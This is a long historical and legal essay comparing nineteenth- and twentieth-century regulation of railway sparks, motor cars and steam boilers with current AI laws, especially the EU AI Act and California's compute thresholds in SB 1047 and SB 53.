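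Wilde (2017) explains in *All the queen's horses* that the case depended on the clause allowing locomotives in the company's Act of 1823. Officials had nearly struck out this clause. Parliament can hardly have weighed how steam trains would affect passing horses when no public railway yet used locomotives. The Act was premature in that nobody yet knew the harm, but the court treated it as a considered decision about that harm.

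The courts were harder on railways over fires at first. In an 1846 case, the judges thought a company's failure to fit a spark arrester, usually a wire mesh that caught cinders, was strong evidence of negligence. Later, sparks from a Taff Vale Railway engine burned eight acres of woodland in South Wales. The company had paid for earlier fires there, and everyone accepted that it had done everything practicable to make the engine safe. Baron Bramwell, the trial judge, thought it should pay anyway, because running engines that kept starting fires despite every precaution was itself blameworthy. In a later case, he argued that a railway ought to be able to cover all its expenses, including the cost of any woodland it burned.

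The appeal court disagreed in *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* (1860). Chief Justice Cockburn accepted that a person who keeps something dangerous is normally liable for the harm it does, even without negligence. But Parliament had authorised the use of locomotives, so a company that took every precaution was not liable. The ruling protected most of the network, because the Railways Clauses Consolidation Act of 1845 contained a standard clause allowing locomotives.

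The Festiniog Railway in Wales had no such protection. Its Act of 1832 provided only for horses and stationary winding engines, and nobody amended it when the company began to use locomotives. In 1868, after sparks destroyed a haystack and the building around it, a court held the company strictly liable. A farmer's compensation could therefore depend on whether the railway's Act authorised locomotives.

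### Did Parliament mean to protect the railways?

The economist Ronald Coase used railway sparks as an example in an influential 1960 article, arguing that government action had left victims of the resulting fires uncompensated. The legal historian Brian Simpson objected that judges had created the defence and that there was no evidence Parliament had intended it.

Simpson seems right about 1823, but Parliament had learned a good deal by 1845. In 1836 George Stephenson, Brunel and other engineers gave evidence on fires to a House of Lords committee. The committee found that no spark arrester yet worked without unduly weakening the engine. It therefore recommended that companies pay compensation for fires, rather than be required to fit arresters, to give them a reason to adopt any better device that appeared.

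Parliament included a saving clause in one railway Act that year, preserving the company's ordinary liability for fire. The company was the London Grand Junction Railway, whose line would have run through expensive property in central London. The Act also required wire gauze over every chimney, with gaps of no more than an eighth of an inch. The promoters never built the line.

In 1842 Lord Howick asked Gladstone to make all railways liable for fires. Gladstone replied that the law was less favourable to the companies than Howick believed, which was a fair answer at the time. MPs who passed the standard clause in 1845 therefore knew about the fires but may well have expected the companies to go on paying for them. Parliament has less of an excuse after 1860, since it left the ruling in Vaughan alone for 45 years.

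### The difficulty of proving negligence

A farmer could still win by proving that the company had been careless, but this usually meant arguing with its engineers about locomotive design. In 1892 an insurer sued the Great Western over £1,164 worth of burnt stacks. The company called several of the country's leading locomotive engineers, who testified that spark arresters were unnecessary and weakened the draught. The judge made it fairly clear that he preferred the company's experts, and the jury found for the company in ten minutes.

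The House of Lords ruled in 1893 that railway companies had to use the "best practicable means" of preventing sparks. The company in that case had fitted a new kind of exhaust pipe, which reduced sparks but had been designed to save fuel. It admitted it had never tried the pipe together with a spark arrester. The burden of proof was on the owners of the burnt property, who had no locomotives on which to test the combination, so the company benefited from not having tested it.

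One farmer got a better test by luck in a 1900 case, because two locomotives had been pulling the same train and witnesses saw sparks only from the first. The second had an enlarged smokebox, the chamber below the chimney. The Great Western had been trying this design for six years and had fitted it to a tenth of its engines. The farmer won, but the next year another farmer, with the same barrister and much the same arguments, lost against a different company.

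### The saving clause of 1865 and Powell v Fall

Parliament took more care over road engines. When the Commons committee discussed the Locomotive Bill in April 1865, one member said that the owners' liability for accidents was the public's real security. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, wanted to keep the new rules from weakening that liability. According to Hansard, he proposed a clause under which nothing in the section would "affect the right of any person to recover damages" for injuries from the use of a locomotive, and the committee accepted it. Grey spoke of injuries caused by carelessness, but the clause did not mention carelessness, so it also preserved any stricter liability.

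Courts already gave some support to such liability, and they strengthened it over the next few years. In Rylands v Fletcher, a case about water escaping from a reservoir, judges held that a person who keeps something dangerous on his land is liable if it escapes, even if he was not careless.

The Court of Appeal considered liability for road engines in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack beside the road. The engine's owner conceded that he would be liable under the ordinary law, but argued that the Locomotive Act of 1861 protected him as railway Acts protected railway companies. The court found no such exemption, so he had to pay even though negligence had not been proved. Bramwell, one of the judges, also said that Pease and Vaughan had been "wrongly decided".

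The legal reason for the difference is that a railway company needed an Act to build and run its line, while the Locomotive Acts mostly restricted machines that people were already using on the roads. But it made no difference to a farmer whether a spark came from a railway engine or a road engine. In 1900 Arthur Balfour, leader of the Commons, called the difference in law "a curious discrepancy".

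### The Railway Fires Act 1905

Farmers' organisations campaigned for a change in the law, and a bill passed at the fourth attempt. Under the *Railway Fires Act 1905*, a company's use of an engine under statutory powers "shall not affect liability" for fire damage to farmland or crops. This removed the Vaughan defence, but only for some claims. After lobbying by the railways, a Commons committee had capped compensation at £100, and the farmer had to notify the company within seven days. The Act also excluded buildings, moorland and crops that the farmer had already carted or stacked, so a careful railway company would still not have had to pay for a haystack like the one in Powell v Fall.

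The cap became outdated much faster than the rest of the Act. Parliament raised it to £200 in 1923 and did not change it again until 1981, when it raised it to £3,000, thirteen years after British Rail's last regular steam service. The 1981 law also let a minister raise the cap by order, but according to Wilde, no minister had done so by 2019. The *Railway Fires Act 1905* itself remained in force because of preserved steam engines.

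### The Prussian rule of 1838

Prussia passed its Railway Act within days of the opening of its first steam railway, from Berlin to Potsdam. *Risk and Strict Liability* (Brüggemeier 2012) translates section 25, which made the railway company liable for all damage to the people and goods it carried, and to other people and their goods. The company could avoid liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that the cause was external and unavoidable. "The risky nature of railways" did not count as such a cause, which ruled out the argument that later succeeded in Vaughan.

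The minister responsible had wanted a milder rule that presumed the company to be at fault. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, whom the government consulted, seems to have drawn on a Roman rule that made shipowners, innkeepers and stable keepers liable for their customers' goods. The Roman rule, unlike Britain's toll-road model, did not depend on the means of transport, so it suited railways well.

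Section 25 protected people less in practice than its wording suggested. Savigny wanted it to cover sparks and vibration, but the courts rejected some landowners' claims, particularly where the company had bought land from them. Companies also regularly contracted out of the rule with passengers and workers until new laws stopped them in the 1860s. Brüggemeier says the rule did not hinder the rapid growth of Prussia's railways. This is some evidence that strict liability need not stifle a new industry, although the companies' contracts reduced what they had to pay in the early decades.

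The rule and its successors have lasted, in one form or another, since 1838:

| Law | Who had to pay | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prussian Railway Act, 1838 | Railway companies in Prussia | Injuries until 1871, property until 1940 |
| Imperial Liability Act, 1871 | Railway companies throughout Germany | Deaths and injuries |
| Car law, 1909 | Whoever operated the car | Deaths, injuries and property damage outside the car |
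| Property damage law, 1940 | Railway companies throughout Germany | Property |
| Liability Act, 1978 | Railway and cable-way operators | Deaths, injuries and property |

The wording has changed little. The *Liability Act 1978*, published in translation by the University of Texas School of Law, requires a railway operator to pay for deaths, injuries and damage unless they were caused by force majeure, an overwhelming outside event.

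### Why the rule aged slowly

Section 25 did not mention boilers, chimneys, speeds or brakes, so no improvement in any of them could make it obsolete. The courts applied it to horse-drawn railways as well as steam ones, and its successor applies to electric trains too. Unlike the French boiler formula, it let companies take full advantage of better metal, as long as they paid for any damage.

A company also could not satisfy the rule just by fitting approved equipment. France had a similar rule, created largely by its courts, alongside regulations on spark prevention. In 1902 a court in Toulouse made a railway pay for a forest fire even though the locomotive had complied with those regulations. A company that can be held liable despite complying still has a reason to look for something better than the approved equipment.

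But section 25 covered only the activity it named, so German lawmakers had to write a new law for cars in 1909 and another for aircraft in 1922. A general principle like the one in Rylands v Fletcher can cover a new machine without a new statute, which is one argument for leaving AI to general law. Judges still have to be willing to apply it, and English judges never quite extended it to petrol cars.

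It is harder to show that strict liability made engines safer. The judge in the 1900 case about two locomotives thought it had, and told the jury that foreign companies had developed better smokeboxes to "protect their own pockets". But French regulations required precautions against sparks anyway. Spark arresters were also standard in the United States, even though courts there mostly required proof of negligence. American engines needed them because they often burned wood, which throws more sparks than coal. Without comparable counts of fires, nobody can separate the effect of liability from the effects of regulation, fuel and climate.

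Coase pointed out that compensation can also make victims less careful. A farmer who gets the full price for burnt corn has little reason to plant something less flammable beside the line. French law dealt with part of this problem by banning new haystacks and thatched roofs within twenty metres of the track.

### What liability could not do

Even strict liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, and money is a poor remedy for some kinds of harm. In 1906 a spark set fire to the summer dress of a woman waiting on an English station platform, and she died.

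The victim also has to show where the fire came from. In one 1850s case, a farmer's claim for a field of oats depended entirely on the evidence of a small boy, which the railway's barrister could not discredit. Under either country's law, a farmer had a much weaker claim if nobody saw the fire start.

The defendant must then be able to pay. This was rarely a problem with a large railway company, but a driver could easily cause more damage than he could pay for. Germany made car owners strictly liable in 1909 but did not require them to carry insurance until 1939.

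Paying victims can also hide a danger. Brunel told the Lords committee in 1836 that engines often set fire to hay and corn stacks, but that companies preferred to pay the owners and "keep it quiet rather than have it published". Other railways could not learn from a private settlement, whereas every company could learn what had gone wrong from the Board of Trade's accident reports.

Boiler insurers sent engineers to look for corrosion before a boiler burst, but nobody did the equivalent for sparks. The railway inspectors thought fires beside the line were outside their job, because the fires did not endanger trains or passengers. In 1954 the Ministry of Agriculture, whose own research crops had burned, asked the inspectors to help it find out whether the engines were at fault, but they refused.

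## Rules built to be revised: delegated limits, expiry dates and technical codes

Rules that set a speed limit or a boiler's plate thickness need revising as technology changes, while a liability rule like Prussia's can stay the same. To allow for revision of its motor vehicle rules, Parliament gave a government department some power over the speed limit in 1896, and in 1903 it passed an Act that would lapse after three years. For boilers, American engineers and state governments settled on a technical code that a standing committee keeps revising. The code has kept up with boiler technology much better than either British arrangement kept up with motor vehicles, though it has also caused problems.

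### The speed limit of 1896

The bill that freed light vehicles from the traction-engine laws came out of committee in 1896 without a speed limit, because the committee wanted the Local Government Board to set one by regulation. On 30 July an MP named Luttrell proposed a cap of 14 miles an hour. According to Hansard, he thought the existing offence of furious driving was not enough. Policemen judged it partly by how hard the horse was working, so a driver who whipped a slow horse up to ten miles an hour might end up in court, while one with a fast horse could do twelve without trouble. That test would not work for a car, which ran as smoothly at one speed as at another.

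Henry Chaplin, the Board's president, was reluctant to set a fixed limit, since a speed that suited the country would be wrong for the Strand. Captain Bethell objected to one because he expected these machines to become lighter and better, and he said Parliament should leave their speed to the authorities. Several members thought 14 miles an hour was too fast, and the Central Chamber of Agriculture wanted ten. Sir James Fergusson answered that stagecoaches used to go faster than ten, and that a car could stop more easily than a heavy coach with four horses and no brake. The Solicitor General suggested the compromise that passed, a cap of 14 or "any less speed" that the Board might prescribe.

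The compromise suited members who feared fast cars but did not answer Bethell, because the limit would need to go up if cars improved and the Board could only bring it down. The Home Secretary had held the same kind of one-way power over traction engines from 1861.

The Board used its power five days before the Act took effect. Its order of 9 November 1896, reprinted in Motors and Motor-Driving's *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, set a limit of 12 miles an hour for most cars, eight for vehicles of one and a half to two tons, and five for heavier ones. No vehicle could exceed six while towing. Chaplin signed the order, although he had told the Commons that 14 was not unreasonable. He had also said the regulations would follow local needs, but the limits were the same in towns as in open country. The order dealt with local conditions only through a general rule against driving faster than was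 "reasonable and proper" for the traffic.

The speed limits were to last for six months "and thereafter until we otherwise direct", so they had no fixed expiry date and continued unless the Board ended them. They were still in force when Motors and Motor-Driving printed them alongside petrol regulations from April 1900. John Scott-Montagu, a motoring MP, thought everybody ignored the 12 mph limit.

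Other parts of the order left more room for new designs. A car needed two independent brakes, and each had to be able to lock two wheels on the same axle or stop the car just as well by some other means. Tyres had to be flat and of a minimum width, but pneumatic tyres could be round.

After Parliament raised the cap to 20 mph in 1903, the Board could still impose a limit of 10 mph in particular places if the local authority applied, as the London County Council did in a notice in The London Gazette (1912). How readily the Board used this power depended on who ran it. John Burns, its president from 1905, told the Commons in 1908 that it had received forty applications in two and a half years and refused only four. Another MP replied that before Burns arrived, the Board had sent councils a circular telling them not to bother applying.

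### The Act that was due to lapse in 1906

The UK Motor Car Act was a compromise between motorists and their opponents. Councils had to register every car for a fee of twenty shillings, and to license any resident aged 17 or over who paid five shillings and was not disqualified. It required no driving test. The Act banned driving dangerously at any speed and exceeding 20 miles an hour.

The Act was due to expire at the end of 1906, which led to an inquiry. In 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission, partly to advise on what should replace the Act. On 10 July 1906 a government spokesman told the Lords that the Commission had held forty sittings, examined 120 witnesses and would probably report within a fortnight. He added that the government intended to continue the Act for another twelve months (Hansard (1906)). This was a sensible stopgap, since ministers did not yet have the report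 on which to base a new law.

According to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*, the report recommended abolishing the 20 mph limit for light cars, though only by a majority, and introducing a 12 mph limit where drivers needed to take care, such as in towns and villages. The government did not act on the report. In June 1907 Burns said that Parliament would probably have no time for a bill that year (Hansard, 1907). The Lords debated the report that July, and one peer called abolishing the limit its most important recommendation. Another peer recalled that Lord Montagu (formerly Scott-Montagu) had hoped Parliament would not legislate in the hottest part of summer, when the dust made motorists most unpopular (Hansard, 1908).

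Each year the government listed the Motor Car Act in an Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, the kind of bill that had kept the Locomotive Act of 1865 in force. In July 1908 Harold Cox asked the prime minister, Asquith, whether the House could discuss the Act's inclusion. Asquith replied that he understood it was "not competent to discuss the merits" of individual Acts on the list (Hansard (1908)).

In committee, however, a member could move to take an Act off the list. Hansard's *Expiring Laws Continuance Bill* records that an MP named Mackarness tried this in the middle of the night. His seconder called the Motor Car Act "an absolute failure". Arthur Markham complained that London's motor buses did 18 miles an hour when their limit was 12, and that the police commissioner had admitted to allowing them four miles an hour over it. The chair stopped Markham from going through the Act's clauses,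 because he was allowed to give only general reasons for dropping it. Markham then said that every motorist broke the law, himself included. He said he had chased cars down his own street at thirty miles an hour to measure their speed, and Burns replied that those drivers might have been doing the same.

Burns argued mainly that dropping the Act would make things worse, because registration, licences, the speed limit and the penalties for reckless driving would all end. The seconder disputed the point about reckless driving, because he thought the common law would still apply. Burns promised to send councils a circular about their powers but said there could be no amending bill that year. Mackarness withdrew his motion, saying he had only wanted to find out what the government intended.

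Other members had the same trouble with other Acts that night. Luttrell, who had proposed the 14 mph cap in 1896, objected to the rules on buying land in the Light Railways Act. The deputy chairman told him he could move to drop the whole Act but not part of it. Another member attacked an 1840 Act that exempted traders' stock from local taxes. Parliament had passed it for one year and then renewed it for sixty-seven years. The member thought it so unjust that no government had dared to make it permanent, which suggests that annual renewal can protect a bad law by sparing ministers from defending it.

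The Motor Car Act's critics also disagreed with each other. The Commission's majority wanted to abolish the general speed limit, while Markham and Mackarness wanted tougher treatment of motorists. Each side could prefer another year of the existing Act to the other's replacement. Parliament had also put the speed limit, the most disputed part of the law, in the same temporary Act as registration and licences, which few people wanted to lose. If the speed limit alone had been temporary, Burns could not have defended it by warning about the other two, although the government could still have added it to the annual list.

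Renewal did not make people obey the limit. Cox told the Commons that many motorists habitually exceeded it and boasted about it, and suggested fitting every car with a sealed device that would cut the engine and apply the brake at the legal speed. Burns cited the engineering difficulties and cost (Hansard (1908)). In the Lords, a speaker in Hansard's *Second Reading* said people regarded speeding much like breaking a by-law, with "no stigma" attached.

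The 20 mph limit still applied in 1926, when police summoned 243 people after a speed trap on the Great West Road in London. Commercial Motor's *Great West Road Police Trap* reports 139 convictions for exceeding the limit and only 11 for driving at a dangerous speed, with 93 cases still unheard. The police had charged nearly everyone with both offences as alternatives. The magistrates may have thought that 20 mph was well below a dangerous speed on a road fifty feet wide, but exceeding a fixed limit is also easier to prove. The Road Traffic Act 1930 replaced the Motor Car Act 24 years after the older Act was first due to lapse.

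### Brockton and the boiler code

In the United States, federal steamboat law did not cover boilers on land, and few states did much about them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives a total of 159. Of the 170, sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47, and steamboats, tugs, dredges and similar craft had 15, but without the number of boilers in each group, these counts don't show which was safer. Machine builders and other engineers founded ASME that same year, mainly to exchange technical information.

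In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, with more than 300 people inside. The building collapsed, burning coals from the boiler started fires, and gas from broken pipes fed them. The explosion and fire killed 58 people, including some in neighbouring buildings, and only about a hundred of those in the factory escaped unhurt. City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) calls it the deadliest American boiler explosion apart from the Sultana, but the Moselle explosion of 1838 killed far more people.

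In 1907, Massachusetts legislators considered a Senate bill, *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion*, and the state created a five-member Board of Boiler Rules. The board published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. By then engineers had a century of experience with high-pressure boilers, so these rules were not premature in any of the three senses.

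Different rules in every state would have made it hard for a manufacturer to sell boilers across the country. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote it (ASME). The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 small pages.

The ASME code has no legal force until a government adopts it. By 1970, 42 states had adopted its rules for power boilers, which make high-pressure steam, and 24 had adopted its rules for other pressure vessels. ASME says that 49 states and every Canadian province have now adopted the code.

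Enforcement relies on stamps and inspectors. ASME authorises a manufacturer to use its stamp, and an inspector examines each boiler before the manufacturer stamps it. Most inspectors hold a certificate from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of state and city chief inspectors. Many work for insurance companies. The system therefore combines a legal standard, as in France, with inspectors paid by insurers, as in Britain.

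### How the code changes

ASME revises the code by publishing new editions. Between editions it can issue a "code case", which permits a material or method of construction that the existing rules do not cover. A maker with a better steel can therefore ask to use it without waiting for a legislature. French boiler makers had no such procedure under the thickness formula of 1828.

As a result, the code grew from 114 pages in its original edition to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition. ASME says over 800 volunteers work on it at any one time. It now includes twelve books on nuclear power plants. A small manufacturer must find it much harder to follow than the original.

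Ships' boilers show what can happen when a legislature sets a technical limit itself. In 1933 Congress required them to have a safety factor of four. ASME later allowed a factor of three for designs with a detailed stress analysis. For a plain cylinder of the same metal, that means a shell a quarter thinner. But the Coast Guard had to keep enforcing the factor of four until Congress changed the law in 1974.

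A House committee called the old margin a "safety or ignorance factor", in a passage quoted in the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 10309* (1974). The committee argued that designers could safely use a smaller margin because they now knew more about the stresses in a boiler. Congress removed the factor of four from the statute instead of lowering it to three, and let the Coast Guard set the standard by regulation so that the next change would not need an Act.

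### Did the code reduce explosions?

*Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's magazine, says that catastrophic failures of boilers and pressure vessels are now rare, though lesser failures are not, and credits codes and standards in the United States and abroad. ASME, which has an interest in saying so, calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding". Neither claim includes a comparison of explosion rates before and after states adopted the code. Better steel, welding and automatic controls would probably have made boilers safer anyway. Many factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors, which would have reduced the number of explosions without making any boiler safer.

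South Carolina was the last state without a boiler law. Supporters introduced twenty bills over thirty years before one passed in 2005. Its earlier accident record is hard to compare with those of other states because it had few statistics; as the National Board complained, no law required anyone to report accidents. Even good figures would have shown more about the effect of inspection than of design rules, since manufacturers who sold boilers in other states were probably already building to the code.

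Industrial users had blocked the earlier bills, mainly because they did not want the state to regulate pressure vessels. The bill that passed left pressure vessels out. While the legislature was considering it, a boiler explosion in Columbia killed an operator named Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill. The governor let it become law without signing it.

### Who writes the rules

The people who know most about boilers tend to work for companies that make, sell or insure them. In 1969 seven of the nine members of the boiler committee's executive committee came from manufacturers, their suppliers or insurers that did business with them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1970). The department accused ASME and the National Board of conspiring to keep out foreign competition by refusing their stamps to any factory outside the United States and Canada. Many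 of those factories could meet the code's technical standards, but buyers and state officials wanted the stamp.

The case never went to trial. Both organisations agreed to treat foreign manufacturers equally, without admitting wrongdoing, in the *Final Judgment* (1972) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. More than a quarter of the companies that ASME accredits to make pressure parts are now outside the United States and Canada.

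A committee member can also misuse the code without changing its text. The code requires a heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small rival, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay in the 1960s. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

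A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and the company then sent ASME a letter asking whether a device with a time delay complied. The chairman drafted the answer, which went out on ASME's stationery and implied that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction but continued to lose business even after the committee replied.

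Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable, although the officials had not acted for its benefit. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuses, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing. Interpreting a code therefore needs as much supervision as amending it.

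The code is also part of the law in most states, but a private society owns the copyright. The Pro Codes Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let organisations keep the copyright in standards that become law, but only if they put those standards online free in a searchable form. *Pro Codes Act Faces Opposition from ASME and Leading Standards Organizations* (New Equipment Digest, 2025) reports that ASME and several other standards bodies opposed the bill. Its supporters have the better argument on this point, because people who have to obey a law should be able to read it without paying.

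Revising a code frequently is of limited use if the law refers to an old edition. J. J. Keller's *56.13030 Boilers* reproduces a federal mine safety rule that still names the 1977 edition of the ASME code. A state that writes a particular edition into its law has to amend the law to keep up each time ASME revises the code. South Carolina avoided this by accepting any new boiler that meets the "most recent edition". It also lets officials approve an unusual design if the owner shows that it is equally safe. But accepting the latest edition means a private committee can change which boilers are legal in South Carolina without anyone there voting on it. Massachusetts still has its own Board of Boiler Rules, whose *Minutes* (2025) show that it was meeting in public 118 years after the state created it.

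## How current AI laws define, measure, report and revise

Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules after a century of explosions. Legislators passed the first broad AI laws within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with much less experience to draw on. They used some of the same methods: a numerical threshold to separate large systems from small ones, a duty to report accidents, and delegated power to change the details later.

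The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. It also covers general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, whatever people use them for.

California's governor vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train very large models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Colorado's 2024 law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and sets no minimum amount of computing power for the models it covers. The state's legislature postponed the law in August 2025, five months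 before it was due to take effect.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an override needs Congress or a court. When Parliament overrode local rules in 1861, it replaced the turnpikes' locomotive tolls with a national scale, whereas a federal law that only cancelled state AI rules would put nothing in their place.

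The table compares the European rules for general-purpose models with the two Californian texts.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | Above 10^25 training operations, or chosen by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | A state agency, for operations only | The legislature |
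| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Planned review | Whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Operations threshold every year from 2027 | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |

### Europe's postponed duties

Most of the duties for high-risk AI in the European Union's AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, postponed them. The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have European safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

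The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the authorities meant to apply them. The Act's high-risk duties are fairly general, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what the duties meant in practice.

France had the same trouble in 1823, when it required tests and melting plates for boilers but took nineteen months to explain how to comply. The French ordinance stayed in force during that time, whereas the EU postponed its requirements. The American boiler code avoided the problem because engineers wrote the standard before states adopted it. The EU asked for standards after passing its law, which was premature in the sense that the regulator did not yet know enough to write the detail.

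The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for the Annex III uses. The final law sets fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan for, but they leave the EU with the same problem if the standards are late again.

High-risk systems put on sale before the duties start are also exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model, so a company needs to have sold only one copy before the duties start. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.

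British railways had a similar exemption. Inspectors could set requirements only for new lines, so the older line at Armagh still had no block signalling when the trains collided. The comparison may be limited, because software changes much more often than railways do. But a company now has a reason to sell an early version before December 2027 and to describe its later changes as minor.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because lawmakers decided that the original wording covered too much. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk. The new wording covers a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only adds convenience or speeds up production does not count. Parliament made a much larger mistake in the 1860s, when it defined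 a locomotive as a vehicle not pulled by animals, and it did not exclude light vehicles until 1896. The EU narrowed its definition in two years, before the duties that depend on it had applied to anyone.

The EU was also able to add to the law quickly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools designed for these purposes, and also general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The second part works like a performance rule, because the Omnibus lists possible safeguards, such as filtering, cleaning the training data or teaching the model to refuse, but lets the developer choose among them.

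### Training compute as a legal measure

The AI models these laws cover contain billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers pass text or other data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

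Legislators like this measure for the same reason that Parliament liked the three-ton limit of 1896: it is easy to check. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, just as a vehicle could be weighed. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, at least among models of the same period. The European Commission explains in a question-and-answer document that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions.

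But a lorry's weight damages the road directly. Compute matters only because of the abilities that it buys, and the exchange rate keeps changing.

Better training methods are one reason. Suppose that every year, improved algorithms halve the operations needed for a given ability. After three years and four months, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one that once took 10^26 and that a Californian law was written to cover.

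Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run by letting it work longer on each question, giving it software tools, or training a small model on a large one's answers. A single figure for training compute includes little or none of this.

A small model can also be dangerous if it is specialised. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note by Keith Lindsey, describes a hypothetical model smaller than OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and trained only on material useful for building a weapon. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The note gives this as just over 3 per cent of SB 1047's threshold, but the correct figure is 0.3 per cent, which strengthens the argument. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing the bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those it covered. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the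 bill, replied that no regulation can reach such models. If he is right, the danger they pose is not a reason to leave large models unregulated.

California took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Inside Global Tech, a law blog. The start-up investor Y Combinator called the number entirely arbitrary in a letter signed by more than 140 young companies. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California still used the number in SB 53 that September. This is a mild case of lock-in, because a threshold that other laws already use is easier to defend than a new one, even after the original has been revoked.

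### The two numbers in SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The bill based that cost on average market prices for rented computers when training began. The dollar test was meant to spare small companies.

In 2024 the two tests covered roughly the same models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Lindsey's note attributes this fall to better hardware and better algorithms, but an algorithm that needs fewer operations does not make each operation cheaper, so only the price and efficiency of the hardware affect this cost.

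A fivefold fall over five years means that the price drops by about 28 per cent a year. The time it takes to get from $155 million to $100 million is

5 × ln(155/100) ÷ ln(155/31) ≈ 1.4 years.

After that, a model could use more than 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill because it cost too little. The table shows the smallest training run the bill would have covered each year, assuming the same steady fall.

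| | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | $112 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The real fall in cost may have been faster. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, took slightly less than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a second-hand account from the company's press office. The bill would have counted the market price of rented computers, and a company's own costs may also be well below that.

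From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operations figure every year. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the agency had no power over the dollar figure. The bill adjusted that figure only for inflation, so it would have risen when it should have fallen. At 3 per cent inflation it would have reached about $113 million by 2029, while the computing it was supposed to measure got cheaper.

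The agency's power to change the operations threshold would therefore hardly have mattered by the time it took effect. In 2027 any model costing more than $100 million would already have used at least 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold below 10^26 would have brought in no new models. Only raising it above 1.7 × 10^26 would have had an effect, by exempting some models. The Local Government Board had the opposite problem, because it could lower the speed limit of 1896 but not raise it, though in both cases the legislature delegated the adjustment that was less likely to be needed.

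SB 1047's second pair of thresholds would have lasted longer. A company that trained a covered model further would have created a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On the same projection, that much computing cost about $47 million in 2024 and would have stayed above $10 million for nearly five years. The drafters seem to have given this pair a comfortable margin but the first pair almost none.

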